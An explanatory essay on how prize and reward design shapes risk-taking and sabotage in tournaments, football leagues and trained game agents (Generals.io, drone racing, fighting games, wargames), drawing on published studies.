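In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate or take advantage of the other, and both do better if both cooperate. Suppose players occasionally get a chance to make their opponent lose 100 points, without changing their own score or being noticed. If organisers pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn, nobody has a reason to attack. If they pay by rank, everybody does, because the victim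 may drop below the attacker in the table. An entrant would even give up a few points to inflict the loss. For example, one who trails a rival by 500 points to 510 could give up five points to attack and then lead by 495 to 410.

How much this matters depends on the game and the field. Oesterheld thinks the problem is fairly minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt others at little loss to oneself, but he expects more opportunities in complex games. With only two entrants, any loss to one is a gain to the other, so hurting the opponent is part of the contest. With many entrants, harming a randomly chosen opponent achieves little because that opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. The exception is a large field in which only two entrants can realistically win and they recognise each other.

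A racing championship can reward a driver for crashing into a rival. Suppose a driver leads by ten points before the last race, and only one rival can still catch up. If both cars crash out, the leader wins the title, so a collision is worth causing if only the standings count. A designer who wanted to discourage such collisions would need to penalize them separately.

Oesterheld's most direct remedy is to pay every entrant in proportion to the points they earn. This also removes the reward for gambling, but he considers it impractical. Much of the reward for winning is attention and prestige, which organisers don't control. Organisers would also be paying people just for entering, and if they charged an entry fee to prevent that, gambling laws might apply.

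Oesterheld therefore prefers to split the entrants at random into groups A and B. Every strategy in group A plays every strategy in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. No entrant competes for rank with anyone it plays, so it gains nothing by hurting an opponent. However, each strategy faces fewer opponents, which makes its score a less reliable measure of its quality. With 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39. (Oesterheld gives the lower figure as 19, but two equal groups would have 20 members each.) The loss of precision matters less in a large tournament, but the incentive to harm others is also weaker there.

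Splitting the field also discourages some gambles. In the example with ten entrants, two groups of five with one prize per group would raise the break-even probability from one in ten to one in five, so the gamble would no longer improve anyone's chances. A gamble that succeeded three times in ten would still be worth taking.

The split also works only if other people respect it. If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run them all against one another and announce an overall winner. If they publish only the scores, readers can still compare the two groups, and the comparison becomes fairer as the groups grow. If such unofficial rankings bring prestige, the incentive to harm rivals returns. To prevent this, organisers could make the tournament hard to reproduce, or publish each score only as a distance from the best in its group. Readers might still work out the original scores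 if nearly identical strategies appeared in both groups.

Publishing only the order of finish would presumably prevent such comparisons, but it would also hide whether the second-placed strategy was nearly as good as the first or far behind, making the tournament less useful as research. Oesterheld also worries that this measure against harming rivals would strengthen the incentive to gamble, because a close second place would earn less recognition.

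### Three points for a win

Professional football is a test case for raising the reward for winning a contest. Leagues traditionally gave two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. England's league raised the reward for a win to three points in 1981, and FIFA, the sport's world governing body, extended the change to leagues worldwide in 1995, hoping for more attacking play and more goals.

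Awarding three points for a win instead of two gives a team more reason to attack only while the score is level. Suppose a team can either settle for a draw, worth one point, or attack so heavily that it will certainly win or lose. Under the old system, attacking risked one point to gain one, so it was worthwhile if the team won more than half the time. Under the new system, it risks one point to gain two, so the threshold falls to one third. A team that is already ahead has more reason to defend, and to stop an attack with a foul, because another goal earns no extra points and conceding an equaliser now loses it two points instead of one.

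Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared Spanish league matches before and after the change. To account for changes in playing style that might have happened anyway, they subtracted any change in how the same teams played in another competition, where incentives had stayed the same. They treated fouls and other unfair play as sabotage, meaning effort to reduce what a rival achieves. According to *The Stones of Galileo*, Palacios-Huerta's later survey of economic research on sport, teams took more shots and won more corners after the change, but also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards, the referee's formal warnings. The number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta also found that attendance suffered.

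The evidence on sabotage is less clear than this summary suggests. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010) point out in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* that Garicano and Palacios-Huerta took their later data from the 1998/99 season, when a new rule allowed referees to send players off for tackling from behind. The new rule might explain some of the extra yellow cards that season. If referees in the other competition applied the same rule, the comparison with that competition should have removed some of this effect.

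Del Corral and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing dismissals (red cards) in the last season under the old system with those in the first season under the new one. Dismissals rose from 0.07 to 0.13 per match for leading teams and fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for trailing teams. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and after adjusting for other features of the matches, the researchers found no significant overall change. The pattern fits the arithmetic, since the leading team now had more to protect. But given the number of matches played, the figures for leading teams amount to only about 27 dismissals in the first season and 60 in the second. The study also had no comparison competition to show whether referees had become stricter with leading teams for some other reason.

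Researchers disagree more about whether the rule made matches more open. Dilger and Geyer (2009) compared German league matches with German cup matches and found fewer draws, more narrow wins and more defensive play by leading teams. Lee and Parinduri (2013), in *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?*, object that the two competitions' shares of draws had begun to diverge before the change. After it, draws in the league did not fall immediately, while draws in the cup became more common, which would make draws in the league look less common by comparison.

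Lee and Parinduri instead looked for a sudden jump in 1995 in the results of 9,560 German league matches played over 31 seasons. They found no significant change in the number of goals, the share of matches with a winner or the margin of victory. The only significant result was that teams behind at half-time scored about 0.12 more goals in the second half, or one extra goal every eight or nine matches. They found no sign that leading teams had become more defensive. Their estimates are imprecise, though, and they could not distinguish an estimated 7% rise in total second-half goals from chance.

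Studies elsewhere disagree on whether the three-point rule increases goals. Shepotylo studied several European leagues from 1990 to 1997 and found fewer draws but no more goals, because teams attacked more when the score was level and defended more once ahead. *Effects of the three-point rule in German amateur football* (Dilger and Froböse, 2018) found fewer draws and more goals in amateur leagues in Westphalia. According to Lee and Parinduri, Moschini studied 35 countries over 30 years and also found more goals and fewer draws overall, but the effects were smaller in Europe, and goals fell in Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic.

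A bigger reward for winning does not seem to have reliably produced more attacking football. Several studies suggest that teams defended their leads more, which could explain why the effect on goals was often small or absent. The evidence that teams fouled more comes mainly from Spain.

### From people to trained agents

Prizes create the same incentives for anyone trying to win them, human or artificial. The football results show that real competitors can respond to such incentives in several ways at once, including ways the designers did not want. The results cannot show whether a trained agent would respond, or how strongly.

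The football clubs knew about the new points system before the season started, and their managers could work out what it implied. An agent trained under the old system would first need retraining or new instructions, and even then it might not discover that fouls are useful. An agent that did discover this might foul more than any footballer, because people are also deterred by the risk of injury, suspension and a damaged reputation. These risks don't affect a simulated player's choices unless the designer builds them into the game or the reward.

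Simulated contests also allow better experiments. A researcher can train two sets of copies of the same agents, one under the old points system and one under the new, keep everything else the same and play thousands of matches. The football researchers couldn't replay the 1995 season under the old system, so they had to argue over comparison groups.

The human evidence applies most directly to the people who enter agents in competitions. Landgraf, for example, wanted to win a prize and chose his basketball model's predictions accordingly.

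A ranking can favour gamblers even if the prize doesn't influence how anyone builds their agent. Suppose five of the ten entrants in the first example built gambling agents and five built safe ones, all without knowing how the contest would be scored. A gambler takes first place 67% of the time, because at least one of the five gambles usually succeeds. If other developers then copy the winner, they will usually copy a strategy that scores 28 on average instead of one that scores 60.

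## Training with a win-only reward and with added rewards: strategy games and drone racing

Agents can learn to attack too often even when they are rewarded only for winning. Two projects on Generals.io, an online strategy game, give useful evidence because the same lead researcher ran both. In 2025, an agent trained only on wins and losses became too aggressive, and added rewards helped correct this. In 2026, another agent trained only on wins and losses, but for much longer, beat the best human players.

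In the two-player version of Generals.io, each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other's. Fog hides most of the grid. When two armies meet, they cancel one for one, so 30 units attacking 20 take the cell with 10 left. Generals steadily produce new units, as do castles, which take 40 to 50 units to capture. At regular intervals, every cell a player owns also gains a unit. A player can therefore capture land and castles, which add units slowly, or gather an army and march on the enemy straight away. If the attack fails, the attacker loses units they may need for defence.

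### Reckless play from a win-only reward

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate people by predicting their next move. They used 16,320 of 347,000 recorded games, each with at least one highly rated player. They then improved the agent by self-play with a win-only reward. The agent soon settled into gathering its army and attacking, with little attention to anything else, and experienced players who defended well could fend it off.

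The attacking style did win games. Self-play raised the agent from around the top 150 on the public ranking to around the top 100, according to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, an online account of both projects. The account describes the style as a local optimum, meaning that small changes made it worse but a very different style would have been better. Training kept reinforcing attacks because they worked well enough, and the agent explored too little to find slower plans.

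This could happen without any bonus for attacking. Suppose the break-even probability is 60%, so an attack improves the chance of winning only if it succeeds more often than that. Against copies of the agent that defend badly, an attack might succeed 75% of the time, so the agent is right to make it in training. Against a good human defender, the same attack might succeed only 40% of the time. The win-only reward sets the correct threshold, but the agent has learned its chance of success against weaker defenders. Longer self-play could fix this if the copies learned to defend.

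### Adding a reward for material advantage

Straka and Schmid's cheaper remedy was potential-based shaping, the form of added reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. They used the potential

Φ = 0.3 Φ_land + 0.3 Φ_army + 0.4 Φ_castle.

Each of the three parts compares the agent's total with the opponent's:

Φ_x = log(agent's x / opponent's x) / log(maximum ratio).

The division keeps each part between −1 and 1. A part is zero when the players are level, and having twice as much as the opponent gives a value of the same size as having half as much, but with the opposite sign.

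The effect of a battle on this potential depends on who is ahead. Suppose one player has 100 units, the other has 80, and each loses 40 in a fight. The leader's advantage grows from 100:80 to 60:40, so the army part of the potential rises for the leader and falls for the other player. If both had started with 100, it would not change for either. With a reward for every enemy unit destroyed, both players would have been rewarded in both cases.

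The potential could also make a trailing agent too cautious early in training, before it has learned to account for the deduction at the end of the game.

The agent with shaping concentrated on building an advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the agent without shaping. Straka and Schmid then added a small pool of past opponents to make the agent more robust. The table shows each agent's win rate against each of the others, with 2,000 games per pair and margins of error of about two points.

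| Agent | Against imitation only | Against self-play | Against shaping | Against opponent pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 31.2 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| With self-play added | 68.8 | – | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| With shaping also added | 73.6 | 71.9 | – | 29.8 |
| With an opponent pool also added | 73.6 | 78.4 | 70.2 | – |

Shaping seems to have helped much less against the imitation agent, raising the win rate only from 68.8% to 73.6%. Under the Elo formula, an agent that beats the self-play agent 71.9% of the time should beat the imitation agent about 85% of the time. Part of the shaped agent's advantage seems to come from handling the self-play agent's aggressive style well. This fits the observation that good defenders could exploit that style, but it also means 71.9% overstates how much shaping helped against opponents in general.

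The margins of error account for luck in individual games but not in training, because the table compares only one agent of each kind. Straka and Schmid also judged aggression by watching the agents play, and they don't report how many attacks the agents made or how often attacks failed. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* offers some further support, reporting that agents trained with several different weightings of land, army and castles all beat the unshaped agent comfortably. Some of them captured castles, which the unshaped agent never did.

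The different weightings also produced different styles of play. One agent expanded more aggressively, another hoarded its army, and a third prioritized castles. By the shaping theorem, all these reward schemes have the same optimal policies, so the differences suggest that training stopped well short of optimal play.

The final agent, trained with both shaping and the opponent pool, ranked among the top 25 human players. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest earlier program, but only about 10% of its games against the top five human players.

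### Superhuman play on the win-only reward

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the human games, the shaping and the opponent pool. Their agent started from random play and trained only against its current self, again with a win-only reward. Two random players almost never capture a general on a full-sized board, so the agent would have learned almost nothing from this reward at first. The researchers therefore began training with the generals only 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 cells. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random.

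Training took seven days on four H200 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. The agent then competed in the public ranking for two months, from April to June 2026, without further training. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Against people rated 100 or more, the strongest group, it won 110 of 158 games. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent and lost the other because of a connection failure.

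The agent's results against leading players give some indication of how exploitable it was. In its longest series against one person, Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, lost 189 of 256 games. Another leading player, shimatetsu, lost 32 of 50. Both had many chances to learn its patterns of play, but strong defenders evidently did not find the easy counter that had worked against the aggressive agent of 2025. Training a new opponent specifically to beat the agent would be a harder test.

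Straka and colleagues also tested directly how much shaping helps. They trained four agents with the win-only reward and four with potential-based rewards added, each on a single processor with otherwise identical settings. The potential weighted army and land at 0.3 each and left out castles. These agents had smaller networks than the final agent and played on smaller boards.

For roughly the first seven hours, the shaped agents were weaker on average, perhaps because the generals started so close together that a quick capture mattered more than land. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of games against the others. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to about 90 points and the win rate to 65%.

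Individual results varied widely around that average. Straka and colleagues paired each shaped agent with an unshaped one that had started from the same random seed. After 48 hours, two of the four pairs were practically level, while in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. They expect the lead to narrow further with more training, but they did not run these agents for longer.

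### What the two Generals.io projects show together

The 2025 agent shows that high-risk aggression can arise without any event reward, at least when training is short, but the 2026 agent shows that a win-only reward doesn't always produce it. The projects differed in too many other ways to establish that extra training explains the difference.

| | 2025 self-play | 2026 self-play |
|---|---|---|
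| Starting point | Imitation of human games | Random play |
| Network | Convolutional network, with only the output layers trained further | Transformer, trained throughout |
| Opponents | Recent versions of the agent | The current version |
| Curriculum | None reported | Generals start close together, then further apart |
| Computing | 36 hours on one H100 processor for the best agent | Seven days on four H200 processors |

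The gap in experience was larger than the gap in processor-hours because the 2026 project used a far faster simulator. At the speed Straka and Schmid report for a 12-core computer, 36 hours would produce about 450 million steps of play. The 2026 agent trained on about 40 billion steps, which is nearly a hundred times as many by these rough estimates.

Any of the other changes might have mattered too. Human habits may be harder to train out of an agent that starts by imitating people, and an agent that can adjust only its output layers has less freedom to learn new plans. According to the online account, updating the whole network barely helped in 2025, though on a small computing budget. To isolate the effect of training time, someone would have to continue the 2025 win-only training for much longer and count the failed attacks.

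The controlled test from 2026 isolates the effect of the added reward, but it measured strength, not aggression. It therefore supports the claim that shaping speeds up learning, but the evidence that shaping reduces reckless attacks still comes from the 2025 observations. Even the test's 24-hour runs used about 1.3 billion steps of play, more than the estimated total for the 2025 run. Shaping looks like a reasonable remedy for overaggressive play if a developer has a small budget, but it may not be needed with a large one.

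### Drones that race to stay ahead

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) tested the same choice in drone racing, where a failed attack can end in a crash. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, they trained simulated drones to fly through gates, then raced them in pairs over three laps. They compared two kinds of reward, each with and without an opponent in training.

| Reward | Trained alone | Trained against an opponent |
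|---|---|---|
| Dense | Getting closer to the next gate | The same, plus gaining ground on the opponent |
| Sparse | Passing gates and completing laps | The same, with more points for being ahead |

The sparse reward depends on more than winning. A drone gets 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind and 50 for completing a lap first. It loses 2 points for a crash that ends its race, 0.1 for lesser contact and a small amount for turning sharply. Most of these rewards and penalties are tied to events, but the largest depend on which drone is ahead.

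The point values make a trailing drone slightly more cautious than a reward for winning alone would. A drone that is behind at the last gate gets 5 points if it follows the leader through and 10 + 50 = 60 if it overtakes, and it loses 2 if it crashes. If we ignore the penalty for turning, it should attempt the pass when the chance of success is above (5 + 2) / (60 + 2), or about 11%, whereas a drone rewarded only for winning should attempt it at any chance above zero.

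Flying alone without obstacles, the drones with dense rewards completed 100% of their runs on a figure-of-eight track and 98% on a more complex one, and their laps were faster than those of drones trained alone with sparse rewards. With obstacles, the drones with dense rewards completed no runs on either track. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it, and the dense reward deducted points for doing so. The drone trained alone with sparse rewards completed 98% of its runs on the figure-of-eight track with obstacles, but none on the complex one.

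The dense reward resembles a potential-based reward whose potential rises as the drone approaches the gate. The drone therefore regains the points it loses on a detour when it later approaches the gate, but a drone that never gets past the obstacle never learns this. The theorem also does not ensure that shaping preserves the objective of winning here, because solo training included no reward for winning.

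In simulated races, the drone trained with the sparse reward against an opponent won 91.17% of the time on average, across three rivals and four track layouts. Without obstacles, it beat the drone trained alone with dense rewards in all 50 races on the figure-of-eight track and in 42 of 50 on the complex one. Its lowest win rates were 62% against the drone trained alone with the sparse reward and 66% against the drone trained with dense rewards against an opponent, both on the figure-of-eight track. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these results partly to rivals that flew into it or behaved erratically in ways it had not encountered in training. Some of the races it did not win were draws, in which both drones crashed.

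### Why a reward for overtaking did not help

The dense reward for competitive training added points at each step for gaining ground on the opponent when the opponent was between 5 metres behind and 10 metres ahead. Earlier researchers had used a similar reward for car racing in the video game Gran Turismo. Drones trained with this reward often lost more races than drones trained alone, and they still failed on tracks with obstacles.

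Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that the drone may have settled on a poor strategy because two dense rewards are hard to balance, but they did not test this explanation. A simpler explanation for the tracks with obstacles is that the overtaking reward further discouraged detours. The deduction for moving away from the next gate still applied, and a drone that takes a detour also temporarily loses ground to its opponent.

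The drones still learned to overtake under the sparse reward, which they received for being ahead at a gate and not for passing. They also adjusted their risks to the state of the race. When a drone on the complex track faced an opponent that was still flying, it reached 9.9 metres per second and passed the final gate at 8.3. When the opponent had crashed, the drone reached only 8.7 and passed the final gate at 5.4, although the designers had written no rule telling it to slow down. With nobody left to overtake it, the drone was sure of the points for leading as long as it kept flying, so it had little to gain from flying faster.

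Some of the tactics harmed the rival. In one race with real drones, the leader took a wide line into a gate and forced the follower outwards into the frame. The reward penalized each drone for its own crashes but not for causing the other's. In a two-drone race, such blocking serves the objective of winning.

The drones trained with the sparse competitive reward also transferred better from simulation to real flight than those trained alone with dense rewards. On the figure-of-eight track, their average real speed differed from the simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the drones trained with dense rewards. The competitively trained drones also crashed less often and were the only ones to complete the track in real flight when it had obstacles.

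However, each pair of drones flew only three real races. On the figure-of-eight track, the sparse competitive drone beat the dense solo drone, but the two had the same average win rate against the whole field because the sparse drone drew all three races with the dense competitive drone, which lost to every other rival. In two of those draws, the sparse drone had a clear lead before it crashed. Pasumarti and colleagues think the rival's unusual flying put it in situations it had not met in training. A sparse reward therefore doesn't remove the problem seen in Generals.io, where an agent misjudged its risks against unfamiliar opponents.

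### Races with more than two drones

When several drones race together, the safest policy may not be the one that wins most often. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Drones trained alone won the most races but failed to finish most of those they entered. Drones trained against a varied group of opponents, including earlier versions of themselves, collided half as often and finished most reliably, and their average lap took only 0.03 seconds longer.

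Geles and colleagues note that the reckless policy may be the better choice if only first place counts, while any scoring that rewards consistent finishing favours the safer policy. The contest with ten entrants showed the same winner-takes-all effect, but here the agents' speed and crash rates came from training. Geles and colleagues' reward also includes a coefficient for proximity to other drones, which gives designers some control over the balance between speed and safety.

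Geles and colleagues also raced the trained drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Flying alone, he completed all ten of his trials, but in five one-on-one races he completed only 53% of the distance on average before crashing. He was usually behind, and he tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up. The trained drones kept similar safety margins whether they were ahead or behind. The researchers regard this as an advantage for robots that fly near people. But if the goal is only to win a single race, such risks may be sound for a pilot who is behind.

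## Penalties, action costs and badly scaled bonuses: further controlled experiments

A designer whose agents attack too often may try to reduce attacks by making the penalty for a loss larger than the reward for a win, or by penalizing each attack. Either change can make the agents passive instead. Suppose two agents can fight until one wins, or hold back until time runs out, in which case both score 0. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, fighting has a positive expected score for any agent whose chance of winning is above one half. Unless the two are equally likely to win, one of them has a reason to attack.

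If the designer changes a loss to −2, fighting is worth p − 2(1 − p) to an agent that wins with probability p, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. When both agents' chances lie between one third and two thirds, neither attacks and the match times out. Fighting is now a joint loss, since the two agents' rewards add up to −1 after a fight and 0 after a timeout. Deducting 0.1 per attack has a milder effect. With a loss back at −1, the attacker needs a 55% chance of winning, so neither agent attacks when their chances are between 45% and 55%.

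The larger penalty has this effect only because a match can end without a winner. If every match had a winner, an agent would maximise its reward by maximising its chance of winning, whether a loss deducted 1 point or 2.

### Penalties in a simplified wargame

In *MiniHedgemony*, a student project for a Stanford course, Wang and Soatto tested both kinds of penalty. They simplified Hedgemony, a wargame that the research organisation RAND developed to help defence planners think about how to divide limited resources. In their version, an attacker and a defender move simultaneously over 20 turns, and neither sees the full game state. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, then against saved copies of the other side.

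With the game's native scoring, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The attackers' Elo rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1600, and the defenders' from about 1000 to nearly 2000. Wang and Soatto then tried a loss-averse reward, which penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and an action-cost reward, which discouraged unnecessary or high-cost actions. With these rewards, the agents explored less, played passively and often let the game time out. In several runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing.

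Wang and Soatto had planned to compare the styles of play that each reward produced, but only for rewards under which later versions reliably beat earlier ones. That never happened with the altered rewards, so there were no stable strategies to compare. They also don't state how large the penalties were. Their results show that some penalties of this kind can make agents passive in this game, but not whether smaller penalties would have made them sensibly cautious.

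Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewards caution and that the penalties rewarded it a second time. This is plausible, but testing it would require a version of the game that rewards caution less. Unstable training may also have contributed. Under an earlier training method, the agents had improved, collapsed and only partly recovered, until Wang and Soatto penalised them for drifting too far from a saved copy. A better method might also have improved the results with the altered rewards.

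### Why risk aversion is hard to write into a reward

Wang and Soatto connect their result to *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* by Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022). They paraphrase that paper as showing that simple attempts to build risk aversion into a reward usually make agents too cautious, and that in general no altered reward produces the behaviour the designer wants.

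Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a result that supports the second claim. They study ordinary reward functions, which give a fixed number of points for taking a given action in a given state, whatever happened earlier. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 11 points or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5 points, so an agent that maximises its average total takes it.

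A designer who prefers the reliable 5 points could value each total at its square root, so that extra points matter less as the total grows. From a starting total of zero, the safe option is worth √5, or 2.24, and the gamble averages half of √11, or 1.66. But if the agent already has 100 points, the safe option is worth √105, or 10.247, and the gamble averages (√100 + √111) / 2, or 10.268, so the agent should gamble. An ordinary reward cannot produce this switch if the state leaves out the running total, because it assigns each action the same reward at 0 points as at 100.

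Skalse and Abate prove the general result for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two ordinary rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. The square root and the other standard formulas for risk aversion change totals in ways that this result rules out.

The result covers even sequences that the rules of a particular game make impossible, so designers may still be able to get around it in that game. If the state includes the running total, the designer can reward the agent with the increase in the square root of that total. Gaining 11 points then gives a reward of 3.32 from a total of zero but only 0.54 from a total of 100. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total, which is what the designer wanted. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that exceptions exist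 in particular environments, but object that a designer would need to know the environment in detail and that the reward would not work in a different one. The need for detailed knowledge is less of an obstacle in a game that displays the score.

The theorem also doesn't limit a designer who only wants the agent to win. With two outcomes, every reward that is higher for a win than for a loss is a rescaled version of +1 and −1, so there is no separate risk-averse way to value them. An agent that attacks too often in such a contest has misjudged its chances or is responding to some other reward. A designer can choose risk aversion when the objective is a total, such as points over a season.

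### Learning only from the worst games

Greenberg and colleagues train agents directly to improve the average of their worst results, for example the worst 5%, instead of trying to write caution into the reward. They show that the usual way of training for this average can also fail.

In one test, an agent crosses a maze to reach a target worth 16 points and loses a point for each step, up to 32. A short path passes a post that is guarded in 20% of games, and in those games the agent loses another 32 points on average. The expected loss from the guard is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose by taking the extra steps on the long path. The short path therefore gives a higher average score, but the long path scores higher in the worst 5% of games.

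The usual method plays a batch of 400 games and learns only from the worst 20. The agent took the long path in up to half the games of a batch, but those games scored too high to be among the worst 20, so it never learned from them. In most batches, the worst games all scored −32 because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the target, so the method had no differences to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

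Greenberg and colleagues first let the agent learn from all the games, gradually narrowing the selection to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. They also made costly guards more common during training and corrected for this when updating the agent. The agent learned the long path only when both changes were in place. With gradual narrowing alone, it settled on the short path.

In a driving test, an agent trained with the usual method stayed too far behind the car it was supposed to follow. It did worse than an agent trained for the average result, even when judged by its worst runs. Excessive caution can therefore come from the training method as well as the reward. The agents in MiniHedgemony may have stopped attacking after some early attacks failed badly, before they learned to attack well, but Wang and Soatto did not test this.

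### How a fighting game can reward the loser

Weighting damage dealt above damage taken pushes agents the other way, toward attacking. The fighting-game benchmark FightLadder does this in the games where its weight λ is 3. Li and colleagues introduced its damage-based reward because their standard algorithms could not learn to play well from wins and losses alone.

The reward was meant to be higher, on average, for the player who wins more often. The damage terms satisfy this in a single match between fighters who start with equal health, because the winner's lead in reward is (λ + 1) times its final lead in health, which is positive for any λ above zero.

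This need not be true on average. Suppose both fighters start with 100 points of health, and A wins 60% of matches with 10 points left but loses the other 40% without landing a hit. A's average lead in health at the end of a match is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. At λ = 3, A earns 136 less per match than its opponent from the damage terms, even though it wins more often. A fixed bonus for winning, with an equal penalty for losing, would have to exceed 340 to correct this, which is more than three times a fighter's full health. FightLadder's bonus instead grows with the winner's remaining health, which favours the opponent here because it wins with full health.

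An agent can learn to lose even when the winner of each match earns more than the loser. During training, it learns which of its own ways of playing earns more, and it doesn't compare its reward with the opponent's. If trading blows and narrowly losing earns more than winning cautiously on time, the agent can learn to trade blows and lose.

| Style | Damage dealt | Damage taken | Result | Reward at λ = 1, before the bonus | Reward at λ = 3, before the bonus |
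|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 10 | Win on time | 10 | 50 |
| Trading blows | 90 | 100 | Loss | −10 | 170 |

At λ = 3, the opponent that wins the exchange of blows earns 3 × 100 − 90 = 210, which is still more than the 170 the agent earns by losing it. But the agent would earn only 50 by winning cautiously.

If the bonus equals the winner's remaining health, the cautious win earns 50 + 90 = 140 and the loss earns 170 − 10 = 160, so the loss still earns more. With double the bonus, the win would earn 230 and the loss 150. Li and colleagues report how the bonus varies with health but not how large it is, so these figures illustrate a possible problem rather than their agents' actual results. The problem does not arise at λ = 1, because the damage terms then equal the agent's lead in health, so every win earns more than every loss.

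Li and colleagues chose the values of λ for practical performance and report no experiment that varies it, so they did not show how far it controls aggressiveness. In a related test against the game's built-in fighters, they gave the agent ready-made special moves, which could have made an attacking style easier to learn. The agent's overall win rate did not improve significantly, and they note that using these moves constantly leaves a fighter vulnerable.

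### A bonus that kept paying

A bonus for a useful action can also do harm if it is far too large. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), an independent study by a high-school student, describes a two-agent game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent paints the tiles it steps on and can spend a step locking the tile beneath it so that the opponent can never take it. The agent holding more tiles after 250 steps wins.

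Locking tiles helps an agent win, so the first version of the reward included a bonus for it. The bonus gave 0.05 points at every step for each tile locked so far, instead of once per lock. Five tiles locked at step 50 would earn 0.05 × 5 × 200 = 50 points over the remaining 200 steps, or 10 points per tile. Gaining a tile earned 0.1 points, and winning earned nothing. After 84,000 training games, the agent won only 26.8% of games against an opponent that moved at random.

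Singh reports that total rewards ranged from −10,000 to +10,000 per game. The stated formula cannot produce such large totals, since even 100 tiles locked for all 250 steps would earn only 1,250. Some other error must have inflated the rewards or the reported range. Even the smaller figures show how the bonus could outweigh everything else.

Singh replaced the bonus with a one-time reward of 0.5 for each new lock and added +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first version had also decided the winner by comparing total rewards, and Singh changed this to counting tiles. Singh also scaled the agent's inputs to a common range and improved how training credited early moves for later rewards.

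After Singh fixed the oversized bonus, the agent beat the random opponent in 73.5% of games after 8,000 training games, but in only 21.6% after 12,000. This decline was therefore a separate problem. The agent's win rate in self-play did not show that it was getting worse against other opponents, because the two agents had adapted to each other and stayed evenly matched, each winning about half the games. Singh addressed the decline by using a random opponent in 20% of training games. Ten agents trained this way won an average of 77.1% of their games against the random opponent, with individual results from 55.7% to 93.9%.

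Singh then removed some of the fixes one at a time, training one agent for each case.

| Version | Win rate against a random opponent |
|---|---|
| All fixes, average of ten runs | 77.1% |
| All fixes, the run with the same random seed | 93.9% |
| No reward for winning or losing | 87.1% |
| No random opponents in training | 21.6% |
| No scaling of inputs | 12.6% |
| No improved credit for early moves | 9.6% |

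The three lowest results are far below any result from the ten full runs, so those fixes probably mattered. The difference between 93.9% and 87.1% could easily be due to chance. No test restored only the oversized bonus, so the tests cannot show how much of the original failure it caused. A random opponent is also an easy test, since an agent that plays at random would win half its games against one.

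The agent did not need a reward for winning because the payments for tiles add up to 0.1 times the number of tiles it gains over the game, and the number of tiles decides who wins. The lock bonus matches the objective less closely, even after the repair. An agent that wins with 60 tiles, ten of them locked, earns 6 for its tiles, 5 for its locks and 1 for winning, a total of 12. Its opponent loses with 40 tiles, all locked, but earns 4 + 20 − 1 = 23. Tests against a random opponent might not reveal that an agent locks too many tiles.

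### Similar scores from different play

Ševčík's 2026 student paper from Brno, *Reward Design Selects Coordination Regimes in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows that teams with similar scores can play very differently. Teams of two knights and two archers fought zombies under seven reward schemes, and Ševčík measured how long they lasted. Teams that shared rewards among attackers played aggressively, with knights in front and archers behind, and lasted 608.8 steps on average. Teams that shared rewards with nearby allies moved in a tight mixed group and lasted 583.3 steps, only 4% less.

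The teams that lasted longest, at 701.1 steps, got a bonus for staying alive and a penalty when a teammate died. Caution helped here because the objective was to survive. The advantage also depended on a rule that only knights could break some zombies' shields. When archers could break them too, teams with this bonus and penalty lasted 572.9 steps, while teams that shared rewards among attackers lasted 668.3.

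## Gran Turismo Sophy: tuning a racing agent between recklessness and timidity

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Sony AI trained an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy to race against the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving game for the PlayStation 4. Early versions braked or gave way when other cars came near. A later version rammed its opponents, and the version after that lost a match partly because it hesitated. The team published much of what it changed at each stage, so the project documents in unusual detail how people tried to adjust an agent's aggressiveness.

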